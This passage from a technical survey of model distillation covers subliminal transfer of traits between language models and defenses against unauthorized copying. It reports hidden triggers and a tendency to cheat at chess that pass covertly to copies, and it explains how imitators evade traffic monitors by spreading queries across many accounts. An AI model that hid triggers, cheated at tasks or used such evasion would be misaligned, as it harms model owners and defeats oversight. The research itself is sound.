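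In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) examined what happens after the first training step in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that didn't stand for anything. The target learned to read digits normally. The copy started from the same random weights, since there was no pretrained base, and learned only to match the target's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognized 55.3% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

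The direction that improved the match and the direction that improved digit reading were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they agreed slightly on 78% of the steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part from each update, the copy matched the spare outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. In this network, at least, a very weak but persistent alignment produced the whole effect.

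Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, extend the calculation to many steps for networks of this type. Part of the target's training still has the form that can't make the copy worse, but the influence of other training images adds terms without that guarantee. They also show that the number of spare outputs limits how much can pass through them.

### How much a shared start matters

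In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated what two models can have in common. They mainly used versions of Pythia-160M, a public model with 160 million parameters, that differ in their random initial weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They repeated the tests with OLMo models of 1 billion parameters, some of which were trained on different datasets.

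Each target learned to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one particular animal and then wrote number sequences. The copies were trained on 10,000 of these sequences, and the controls were trained on numbers from the model before it had the preference. Tang and colleagues tried many training settings and counted the runs in which the copy gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. The gains below, in percentage points over a matched control, come only from those runs.

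| Target and copy | Runs that beat every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
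| OLMo, different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |

A shared start helps transfer greatly but is not necessary. Even when both properties differed, 5,010 Pythia runs beat every control, while chance would rarely produce more than 586. The medians overstate transfer in the weaker rows because they exclude runs that did not beat every control, which made up 81% of the runs where both properties differed. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training that damaged the copy's general language ability.

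The broker's case corresponds to the "same model" row, because the insurer and the broker downloaded the same finished weights. Two models would share only their initial weights if two organizations had pretrained them separately from the same random numbers, which is rare among public bases. In OLMo, sharing only the initial weights gave no advantage. This fits the calculation above, where $\theta_0$ is the weights at the start of fine-tuning, after pretraining.

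Sharing a base model no longer helped when the target supplied its probabilities for text that the copy had written. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in 13 the copy learned more from the other model than from a target built on its own base. Unlike a list of numbers, however, the target's probabilities covered animal names, and removing those names from the loss sharply reduced transfer.

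### Skills and hidden triggers

Most experiments on subliminal learning have transferred simple preferences, which a one-line instruction could produce just as well. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) tested more complicated behavior. All the results in the table are same-base and use Qwen models with 9 to 35 billion parameters. The researchers filtered the training data to remove anything related to the behavior.

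| Behavior | Unrelated training data | What the copy saw | Target | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters (accuracy) | 11,000 answers to general instructions | Text | 95.2% | 59.8% |
| Predicting a random network ($R^2$) | 250,000 word lists and 10,000 general answers | Text | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Predicting a random network ($R^2$) | The same | Probabilities | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Answering in French after a female name | 90,000 number sequences | Probabilities | 95.5% | 23.5% |
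| Answering in French after a female name | 4.5 million number sequences | Text | – | Up to 17.0% |
| Cheating at chess | 100,000 number sequences | Probabilities | Nearly all games | 58.3% |

Training on unrelated text can transfer part of a useful skill. The untouched model counted letters correctly 27.3% of the time, and a control trained on its own answers stayed at 26.6%. The copy closed 48% of the gap to the model it was copying when it had adapters on the attention layers only, an unusual choice. With adapters on all layers, it reached 44.1% and closed 24% of the gap.

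The second task was to predict the output of a small neural network with random weights, which no model could have seen in pretraining. Training on text alone taught the copy to answer in the right format, with four whole numbers, but nothing about which numbers to give. Training with probabilities made the copy somewhat better than a simple linear formula, which had an $R^2$ of 0.27, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The results were weaker for two other random networks.

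An imitator who wants a skill should therefore still ask about it directly. For example, the broker would learn far more about slow leaks from letters about them than from the assistant's poems.

The French experiment is relevant to the insurer's secret approval code. Its copies answered in French after female names, but not after male names or with no name, although their training data contained neither names nor French. A trigger can therefore leave traces in other outputs. But the copy trained only on text gave no French answers until it had processed about 3.4 million number sequences. At roughly 40 tokens each, that is about 136 million tokens, while the broker's 20,000 letters contain 14 million. Dubiński and colleagues also did not test an arbitrary 12-character code, which may well be harder to pick up than a broad and meaningful category like female names.

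Chess is the most worrying case, because nobody would knowingly copy a tendency to cheat. In this test, a model could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the positions on the board. The untouched model tried to cheat in 10.9% of games, and copies trained on numbers from harmless targets tried in at most 7.3%.

The letter-counting ability did not transfer to a different base model in the one such test that Dubiński and colleagues report. A Nemotron model trained on the letter-counting target's answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.8% before training. It reached 80.9% when they trained it on letter counting directly, so it could learn the task.

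The broker could copy an unwanted trait without noticing it. Suppose fine-tuning on old claims made the insurer's assistant quick to flag tenants' claims as possible fraud. The broker might collect only letters about owner-occupied homes and still get a copy that is quick to flag tenants, and it would have no reason to test for this. Nobody knows how likely this is, because the experiments deliberately gave their target models strong traits, and nobody has measured what passes from an ordinary customized assistant to a copy built on the same base model.

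### What the numbers carry

In two early explanations, particular tokens carry the signal. According to the first, token entanglement, raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of certain numbers, because a model's output layer can't adjust every token independently. Later work found that the effect persisted without those numbers and traced most of the signal to divergence tokens, the points in a sequence where target models with different preferences would choose different digits.

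Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the copy learns a steering vector from such tokens. A steering vector is a fixed list of values that, when added to a model's internal activations, pushes its behavior in one direction. They measured how the owl instruction shifted the target's activations on average and used that shift as the vector. In same-base tests, when they added the vector without the instruction, the target still produced numbers that passed on the preference. Keeping the instruction but removing the vector stopped nearly all the transfer. In the copy, undoing the change along the direction it had learned removed more than half of the trait.

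This would explain how training on numbers can pass on a liking for owls. The vector makes the target talk about owls, but it also changes which digits the target chooses, in ways that have no meaning. A copy with the same base can reproduce those changes by learning the vector, which also gives it the liking for owls. In a model with a different base, the same digits correspond to some other vector or to none. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the ones that transferred best were usually those for which the vector alone changed the model's stated preference (a correlation of 0.75).

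Liu, Dong and colleagues describe a similar drift along one direction, which builds up slowly. How strongly a single example reflected the target's trait was only weakly correlated with its immediate effect on the copy (0.05 to 0.27). For groups of examples, the correlation with the copy's total drift over 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85.

A single vector probably does not explain all of the transfer. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a vector directly on letter counting, it reached 48.8%, compared with 59.8% for the best copy. It also failed completely on counts from 11 to 15, which the target had never been trained on, while the copy got 11.1% of those right. Tang and colleagues found that the vector's strength no longer predicted transfer in Pythia once they allowed for the strength of the target's preference. Blank and colleagues themselves say that the vector does not account for everything.

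Models may also differ in whether the frequencies of the numbers are enough to pass on a trait or their order matters too. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the target's replies, then replaced every number in the training data with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. In Pythia, 40–92% of the transfer remained, compared with only 5–36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had earlier found that shuffling the numbers between replies from GPT-4.1 nano removed most of the effect.

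### Whether the effect depends on adapters or the optimizer

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. In their tests, transfer rose and then fell as the adapter's rank increased, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found that transfer required adapters, as well as the Adam optimizer. They argue that with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a few weights with very large gradients drown out the weak signal. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion on both points.

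| Same-base experiments | Source of the target's trait | Transfer when all weights train | Transfer with plain SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Hidden instruction | No | Yes |
| Blank and colleagues | Hidden instruction | No | No |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steering vector | Yes | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |

The disagreement is most likely due to the strength of the signal. A steering vector trained for the purpose marks the numbers more clearly than an instruction does, so the copy can learn from them under less favorable conditions. Training settings also matter. SGD needed a much higher learning rate than Adam in Pythia, and Blank and colleagues could not reproduce the successful SGD result with the settings that Nief and colleagues used. Morgulis and Hewitt cite later work by Lawrence Feng, who found transfer at every adapter rank after adjusting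 the learning rate and the amount of data. Subliminal learning therefore does not always require adapters or Adam, though both often help.

The effect is also sensitive to the system prompt. In the wolf experiment, copies trained with Qwen's standard system prompt named wolves 50.4% of the time when that prompt was present and 12.9% when it was absent. A broker who tests the copy under one prompt and deploys it under another could miss a trait or lose it by accident.

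Training data can carry a trait even if a copy trained on it doesn't show the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a search for the instruction that, when given to the base model, best predicts the target's numbers. In theory, the best instruction is the target's own hidden one, since it brings the KL divergence to zero. The search found instructions naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It also worked on numbers that had not changed a copy trained on them, and the trait appeared after two changes to the training. A broker with the insurer's base model could run the same search on the letters it has stored. However, the method has mostly been tested on targets with hidden instructions, and the insurer's assistant may have acquired its habits through fine-tuning.

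### Keeping the copy close to its base

If small shifts away from the base carry unwanted traits, an imitator can penalize those shifts. Yanagisawa and colleagues add a term to the usual loss:

$$L(\varphi) + \lambda(t)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0} \,\|\, p_{\theta_0+\varphi}\big).$$

The weight $\lambda(t)$ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. The method, called liminal training, was tested on number sequences and on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. In the mathematics test, the copy was supposed to learn the mathematics but not the target's favorite animal. The table shows average changes, in percentage points, for five pairs of models with the same base.

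| Training | Animal, after number sequences | Animal, after mathematics | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target without the trait | +0.03 | −0.17 | +25.2 |
| Target with the trait | +3.0 | +3.32 | +23.0 |
| Target with the trait, plus the penalty | +0.2 | +0.85 | +22.2 |

On average, the penalty removed most of the trait and little of the skill. It worked better early in training than late, and more consistently than rewording the prompts or freezing some of the model's layers. But some results were worse than the average, as Gemma-3-4B still showed a gain of 4.1 points in naming the animal, down from 13.3, and Llama-3-8B lost 7.3 points in mathematics.

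In the digit network, the same penalty barely helped. Kitkana and Arora found that it slowed the transfer at first, but the copy caught up as the penalty faded and classified 49.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 55.3% without the penalty. Their results suggest that to block a trait, an imitator has to cancel the part of each update that carries it, which is possible only if the imitator knows what the trait is.

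Liu, Dong and colleagues take that more targeted approach by measuring how far the copy moves along the direction of a known trait and penalizing only movement outside a narrow range. The penalty cut misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the number task, but it doesn't protect against traits that nobody has measured.

In same-base copying, a general penalty discourages every departure from the base model, including the insurer's rules. Mathematics may survive because the base already knows most of it and the data provide a strong training signal for it, while a rule that appears in 3% of letters provides a much weaker one. The broker would have to check how well the copy reproduces such rules with and without the penalty.

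Starting from a different base avoids most of the risk seen with number sequences, but it gives up whatever advantage the shared base gives on ordinary claims. Letters carry more information than numbers, though, and Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text. If the broker trains one copy from each base anyway, it can ask both about topics unrelated to insurance claims. A habit that appears in the same-base copy, but not in the other copy or the untouched base, would be worth investigating.

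## Making copying harder and detecting it

An owner can try to prevent copying by limiting who uses the model and how much, or by changing its answers to make them less useful for training a copy. It can also look for proof afterwards that someone trained a rival model on its outputs. Most of these measures also affect honest customers, who want the same accurate answers that an imitator does. In all the experiments below, the copy and the target started from different bases, so it is partly guesswork how well the defenses would work against a broker who has downloaded the insurer's own base.

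### Accounts and traffic

The simplest defense is a quota. If the insurer allows each account 40 letters a day, the broker needs 500 days to collect 20,000 letters with one account and 50 days with ten. A quota therefore works only if the insurer knows who is behind each account. An insurer with 300 licensed brokers as customers can check them all, but this is much harder for a chatbot service with millions of users.

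The owner can also monitor traffic. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes three systems that do this. PRADA raises an alarm when an account's successive prompts no longer resemble those of ordinary users. QUEEN scores how sensitive an account's prompts are and distorts the answers once the score passes a set limit. D-ADD looks for accounts with an unusual mix of prompts. An imitator can evade all three by spreading the work over many accounts, because each account then looks normal.

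Another weakness of monitoring is that the broker's best prompts for copying, realistic claims of every type, also look the most like ordinary business. Strings of random words or questions about 1,000 repair firms in alphabetical order would stand out.

False alarms limit what the owner can do with a warning. Suppose the insurer has 2,000 accounts, four of which are collecting letters to train a copy, and a detector flags those four along with 1% of the others. Closing every flagged account would shut out about 20 honest customers along with the four imitators.

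### The campaigns of 2026

The largest public cases of detection involve general-purpose models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying its Claude models. *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026), an unofficial summary of the company's post, reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AllMind's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, another summary, attributes about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic does not publish Claude's base models, so if the accusations are true, the copies almost certainly started from different base models.

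The totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic would therefore have had to link the accounts to recognize the campaigns. Nobody can tell from these figures how many campaigns it missed, and closing an account doesn't take back the answers already collected. Anthropic's original post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, also acknowledges that AI companies routinely distill their own models, so its objection is to distilling another company's model without permission.

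*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic says it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) dates the report to September 10. According to a news story carried by radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, Anthropic now accuses seven China-based laboratories, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and links the largest campaign to Alibaba.

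The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, partly through resellers that hide who is sending the requests. They advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, usage out of proportion to the subscription, and traffic on the scale of a large company. They also want providers to compare records with each other, since one campaign may use several services.

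The advisory's passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills that the companies allegedly copied, but not the logs or tests behind the claims. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models and says that R1 came out in early 2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Later versions of R1 and V3 might explain this conflict in dates, though the passage mentions none.

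These are still allegations, made by a company that says it was a victim and by its government. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that similar accusations against DeepSeek in early 2025 drew a rebuttal, and that new accusations followed. They cite DeepSeek's own paper in *Nature* and a news article in the same journal for the rebuttal.

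Javaheri and colleagues expect defenses that examine groups of related prompts to work better than defenses that act on one answer at a time. A single request for a proof looks the same whether it comes from a mathematician or from someone copying the model, but 10,000 such requests may look different depending on who sends them. They conclude from the published reports that providers probably detect copying campaigns only in hindsight.

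The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected imitators. If the insurer did this using its detector, five out of six customers who received altered letters would be honest, and the insurer could face complaints or lawsuits for knowingly sending them worse letters.

### Giving away less in each answer

An owner can apply some defenses to every customer without identifying the imitator. The easiest is to stop returning token probabilities. Libon and colleagues note that many providers once offered them but have since restricted them because of the risk of copying. They also report that OpenAI and Anthropic show customers summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full traces.

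Such measures are not always visible to customers. Libon and colleagues cite a March 2026 leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. By their account, the service silently added invented tool descriptions to some sessions and summarized the model's reasoning between tool calls.

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang compared nine defenses that change or cut a model's answers, using the Qwen pair described earlier. The target, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts once. Jiang applied each defense to these stored answers and trained a separate copy on each version. In some defenses, a second model paraphrased the answers with increasing freedom. In others, the target replaced some answers with plausible wrong ones. The rest cut the working or limited the length. The last column gives the average percentage drop in the target's own scores on the same three tests, as a measure of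 how much each defense worsens the answers honest users get.

| Defense | Copy, mathematics | Copy, programming | Copy, chat (1–10) | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
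| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Final answers only | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| At most 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| At most 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

The mathematics test has 500 problems and the programming test 164, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The differences in those two columns could be due to chance, except for the change in the mathematics score when the working was removed. Wrong answers steadily lowered the chat score. The judge for that score was the same model the copies started from, which may have affected the ratings.

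Removing the working also cut the target's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the working after the target has finished should leave its final answer as accurate as before, although Jiang treats the drop as a consequence of withholding reasoning. The filter may often have damaged or removed the answer too. If so, the copy's poor score doesn't show what happens when an owner returns correct answers without working.

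Jiang concludes that most defenses of this kind fail even against an imitator who doesn't try to get around them. The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion because its main results omit the starting model's score before training. If that model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already solved 65% of the mathematics problems, training on undefended answers added less than 3 points, so there was almost no gain for a defense to prevent. Jiang measures protection by dividing the copy's score with the defense by its score without it. This ratio ignores the base model's contribution, as does dividing a copy's score by its target's.

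### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that estimates how much training on each possible next token would harm a copy, then makes the harmful tokens more likely. Paraphrasing, by contrast, changes answers without regard to how a copy learns from them.

The owner doesn't know which model an imitator will train, so it uses a stand-in called a proxy, with weights $\theta_P$. Let $\ell$ be the proxy's loss on the task that the owner wants to protect, such as the log-probability loss on worked mathematics solutions. Let $v$ be a possible next token and $c$ the text before it. One small training step on $v$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes $\ell$ by about

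$$\eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta_P)\cdot\nabla\log p_{\theta_P}(v \mid c).$$

If this is positive, learning the token makes the proxy worse at the task. Calculating it directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary. But the same inner product also gives the rate at which $\log p_{\theta_P}(v \mid c)$ changes as the weights move in the direction $g = \nabla\ell(\theta_P)$. The owner can therefore estimate the harm for all tokens at once from two versions of the proxy:

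$$\hat\Delta(v \mid c) = \frac{\log p_{\theta_P+\epsilon g}(v \mid c) - \log p_{\theta_P}(v \mid c)}{\epsilon}.$$

The method then works as follows.

1. Before serving any customers, the owner computes $g$ once. It stores the original proxy and a second version moved a small distance $\epsilon$ along $g$, which makes it slightly worse at the task.
2. At each position in an answer, both proxies read the text so far and compute a log-probability for every possible next token.
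3. A token gets a positive score if the worsened proxy finds it more likely than the original does.
4. The owner draws the next token with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{target}}(v \mid c)}{\tau} + \lambda\hat\Delta(v \mid c)\right).$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defense. For example, suppose the target gives "so" a probability of 60% and "thus" 40%, with $\tau = 1$. If $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is 0 for "so" and 1 for "thus", the weights become 0.6 and $0.4e \approx 1.09$, which raises the probability of "thus" to 64%. The sentence still makes sense, but the proxy would learn less from it.

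Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the target, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the copy. The defense worked even though the copy and the proxy came from different model families. For comparison, they tried raising the target's temperature instead. This pushed the copy's accuracy below that of the untouched Llama model only once the target's own accuracy had fallen to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the target could still score 70%.

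A target with 70% accuracy can still produce text that no customer would accept. In one published example at about that accuracy, the trace opens with unrelated words, including "fiber" several times, and a claim that the model can only help with a kind of software request. It then solves the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that tests of such defenses should measure fluency as well as accuracy.

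The same paper argues against running a proxy while the target generates text. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters, two passes through a 3-billion-parameter proxy add about 86% to the computation for each token from a 7-billion-parameter target. The increase would be relatively small for a much larger target.

### How the assumed access changes the result

Libon and colleagues retested antidistillation sampling with the same models and problems. They found that whether the defense looked effective depended largely on what access they assumed the imitator had. Besides the query and data budgets, they specify an interface profile, which covers the API's inputs and outputs and any processing by the provider.

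Under the original assumptions, lowering the target's accuracy by 20% lowered the copy's by about 40%. With somewhat wider but still realistic access to the target, most of the copy's accuracy loss disappeared. A provider could therefore be relying on a published result that doesn't apply to its own API.

Tests of a defense should cover several kinds of access, including the access the provider's API actually offers, and should be repeated whenever the API changes. The imitator's query budget should also be realistic. If a defense makes answers worse, honest customers will ask again, so the test should allow an imitator at least as many calls as those customers would make.

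Javaheri and colleagues report that a defense that looks effective right after copying can stop working once the imitator trains the copy further.

### Rewriting the traces

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) let the target finish its answer, then have another language model rewrite the reasoning. To find a good instruction for the rewriter, they have a language model propose several, then train small proxy models on the reasoning rewritten under each one. They continue the search from the instructions that reduced the proxies' accuracy the most.

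The target was again DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the copies started from Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the best instruction, the copies scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, up to 61.3% lower than when trained on the original traces. The stronger copies lost more, and paraphrasing the rewritten traces before training did not help them recover. Methods that used gradients to choose replacement words worked less well.

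Jiang's paraphrases had no such effect, probably because Jiang told the paraphraser to keep the answers correct and their meaning roughly the same, while Ma, Yeoh and colleagues searched for the instruction that did the most damage.

The rewritten answers were also more accurate than the target's own, by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH. But the rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, has about 17 times as many parameters as the target and corrected some of its mistakes. An owner with a stronger model could serve it to customers instead of using it as a rewriter, and no stronger model would be available if the target were already the best. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may also work less well on models unlike the proxies used to find them.

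Rewriting protects the reasoning but leaves the final answer correct, so each of the insurer's letters must still state whether the claim goes to a human adjuster. Rewriting might obscure how the assistant distinguishes a slow leak from a burst pipe, but a copier could still find the $5,000 limit by comparing the letters for water claims above and below it.

### Sharing randomness between accounts

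Diao and colleagues' Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS) is meant to hinder imitators who use many accounts, and it leaves the quality of each answer unchanged. A program normally draws new random numbers to sample a model's answer to each request, but LADS reuses them across accounts.

1. The owner sorts each incoming prompt into one of many groups of prompts with similar meanings, called buckets.
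2. It counts how many prompts this account has sent in that bucket.
3. It computes the random seed from the bucket, the count and a secret key.
4. The target generates its answer as usual from that seed.

A customer's first and second questions about burst pipes get different seeds, so the answers vary as they normally would. But every account's first question about them gets the same seed, so an imitator with 50 accounts may receive 50 similar answers instead of 50 independent ones.

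In the simplest case, where the model generates samples without prompts, $K$ accounts that each make $T$ requests together receive only $T$ different samples. The usual bound on the gap between a copy's training error and its error on new data then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{KT}$. With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times as large. When prompts fall into $N$ buckets, the main term shrinks like $1/\sqrt{NT}$, so the theory predicts strong protection only if the accounts greatly outnumber the buckets. It predicts little protection if insurance claims fall into 200 buckets and the broker has ten accounts.

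Diao and colleagues tested LADS with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as the target. The model answered ten versions of each prompt. To allow for sorting errors, they had versions in the same bucket share a seed only 70% of the time.

| Copy's starting model | Test | Untouched | Ordinary sampling | LADS | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
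| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

(The paper's text gives smaller GSM8K gains under LADS than its own table, from which these figures come.)

Copying became less effective, but every copy still kept more than half of its gain. The table has no row for a copy trained on a single account's answers, so it doesn't show how much the extra accounts still helped. In a test with image generators and 50 simulated accounts, the copy got steeply worse as the degree of sharing and the sorting accuracy increased together. Its error score (FID, where lower is better) was 8.5 without sharing, 9.2 when both settings were 0.7, 21.1 when both were 0.9, and 29.8 when both were perfect.

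LADS can't stop an imitator who uses one account slowly, and it has no effect if the service always returns the most probable token, because then there is no randomness to share. It could also affect some honest customers, such as a brokerage whose 40 employees each have an account and might get oddly similar letters about similar claims. Diao and colleagues suggest giving separate access to legitimate users who need many accounts.

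### Watermarks as evidence

If prevention fails, the owner may still want to prove that someone copied its model. A watermark is a pattern that the owner adds to the model's outputs and later looks for in a suspect model. Diao and colleagues cite work by Sander and colleagues showing that a model trained on watermarked text retains a detectable trace, even if only a small part of the training text was watermarked.

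Ma, Yeoh and colleagues use a rewriter to add a statement linking a trigger to a response in 10% of the target's traces. To test a suspect model, they give it the trigger and check whether it produces the response. They compared this watermark with four others, asking 20 test questions each time. For each watermark, they measured how often the test flagged a model trained on the watermarked traces and how often it flagged one that wasn't. Without a watermark, the target's accuracy was 88.8%.

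| Watermark | Target's accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 88.8% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99% |
| Hidden wave in the probabilities (GINSEW) | 69.0% | 6% / 16% | 4% / 13% | 8% / 7% |
| Favoring a secret set of tokens (KGW) | 71.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% | 88% / 0% |
| Inserting messages (VIA) | 88.8% | 100% / 2% | 52% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
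| Trigger and response | 91.0% | 100% / 2% | 99% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The synonym test detected every copy but also flagged nearly every model that wasn't a copy, so a positive result doesn't show that a model was copied. The trigger worked best overall. With only five questions, it identified the Llama-3.1-8B copy every time and the Llama-3.2-3B copy 55% of the time. It also remained detectable after three kinds of processing meant to remove it, all of which made the copies less accurate.

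Even a low rate of false alarms can lead to a false accusation when the owner tests many models. If the owner independently tests 50 models that are not copies, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one is wrongly flagged. Each rate in the table comes from 100 trials, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

The insurer could have its assistant call every greenhouse a "glazed outbuilding" and check whether the broker's product does the same. This works only if the broker collects letters containing the phrase. A match would show that the broker's model had learned from the insurer's text, but not who collected the letters or whether they came from the API or from the files of customers who had received them.

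### When both models come from the same public base

A shared base could make prevention easier. The insurer knows which public model it fine-tuned, and the broker has good reason to choose the same one. The insurer could use that base as the proxy in antidistillation sampling or in the search for a rewriting instruction. The estimated harm would then apply to the exact weights the copy starts from, at least for the first small training step. This is an inference, because no defense experiment used the target's own base as the proxy.

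Running two versions of an 8-billion-parameter base beside an 8-billion-parameter assistant for this defense would roughly triple the computation per token. The estimate becomes less accurate as the copy moves away from the base. If the broker suspects such a defense, it can avoid it by training a different public model on the same letters, though Savani and colleagues' results suggest that some of the harm might carry over.

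Copying is harder to prove when two models share a base, because their weights can be similar even if neither learned from the other. The insurer's adapter, described earlier, changes two matrices in each of 32 layers, or about 13% of the model's 8 billion weights. If another company adapted the same matrices for cooking advice, the other 87% of its weights would still be identical to the insurer's, which would prove only that both companies downloaded the same model.

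A court could give an expert both models' weights, and the expert could subtract the public base from each and compare the differences. The calculation in the section on unrelated outputs suggests that copying tends to move the copy's difference from the base toward the target's. But two companies that fine-tune on water claims without copying might also move the weights in similar directions. Without measurements from many independent fine-tunings, nobody could say how much similarity is suspicious.

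The evidence therefore has to come mainly from behavior, and from behavior that the base doesn't already have. Suppose the insurer's assistant makes ten arbitrary choices between two equally good options, such as whether a letter puts the deadline before or after the amount. If independent fine-tunings of the base would match each choice half the time, a rival that matches all ten by chance is a one-in-1,024 event. If the base already leans so strongly toward the same options that independent fine-tunings would match each one 90% of the time, all ten would match by chance in 35% of cases. (Both figures assume that the choices are independent.)

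The provenance test by Nikolić and colleagues, described earlier, has the same difficulty. It measures whether two models agree more often than unrelated models do, and any two models fine-tuned from the same base probably will. The insurer would need to compare the broker's model with other fine-tunings of that base, preferably ones trained on insurance claims from elsewhere, before using the test as evidence of copying. Arbitrary rules and distinctive mistakes would be the most useful to compare, because an honest competitor's model is unlikely to share them.

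Subliminal learning might offer another kind of watermark. The insurer could give its assistant a harmless preference, such as a favorite animal, that never appears in its letters. A copy built on the same base model might still acquire the preference, even if suspicious phrases were removed from its training data. However, the transfer was often weak or absent in the experiments described earlier. Before relying on this watermark, the insurer would have to show that training on its letters transfers the preference and that models fine-tuned from the same base without those letters don't develop it.
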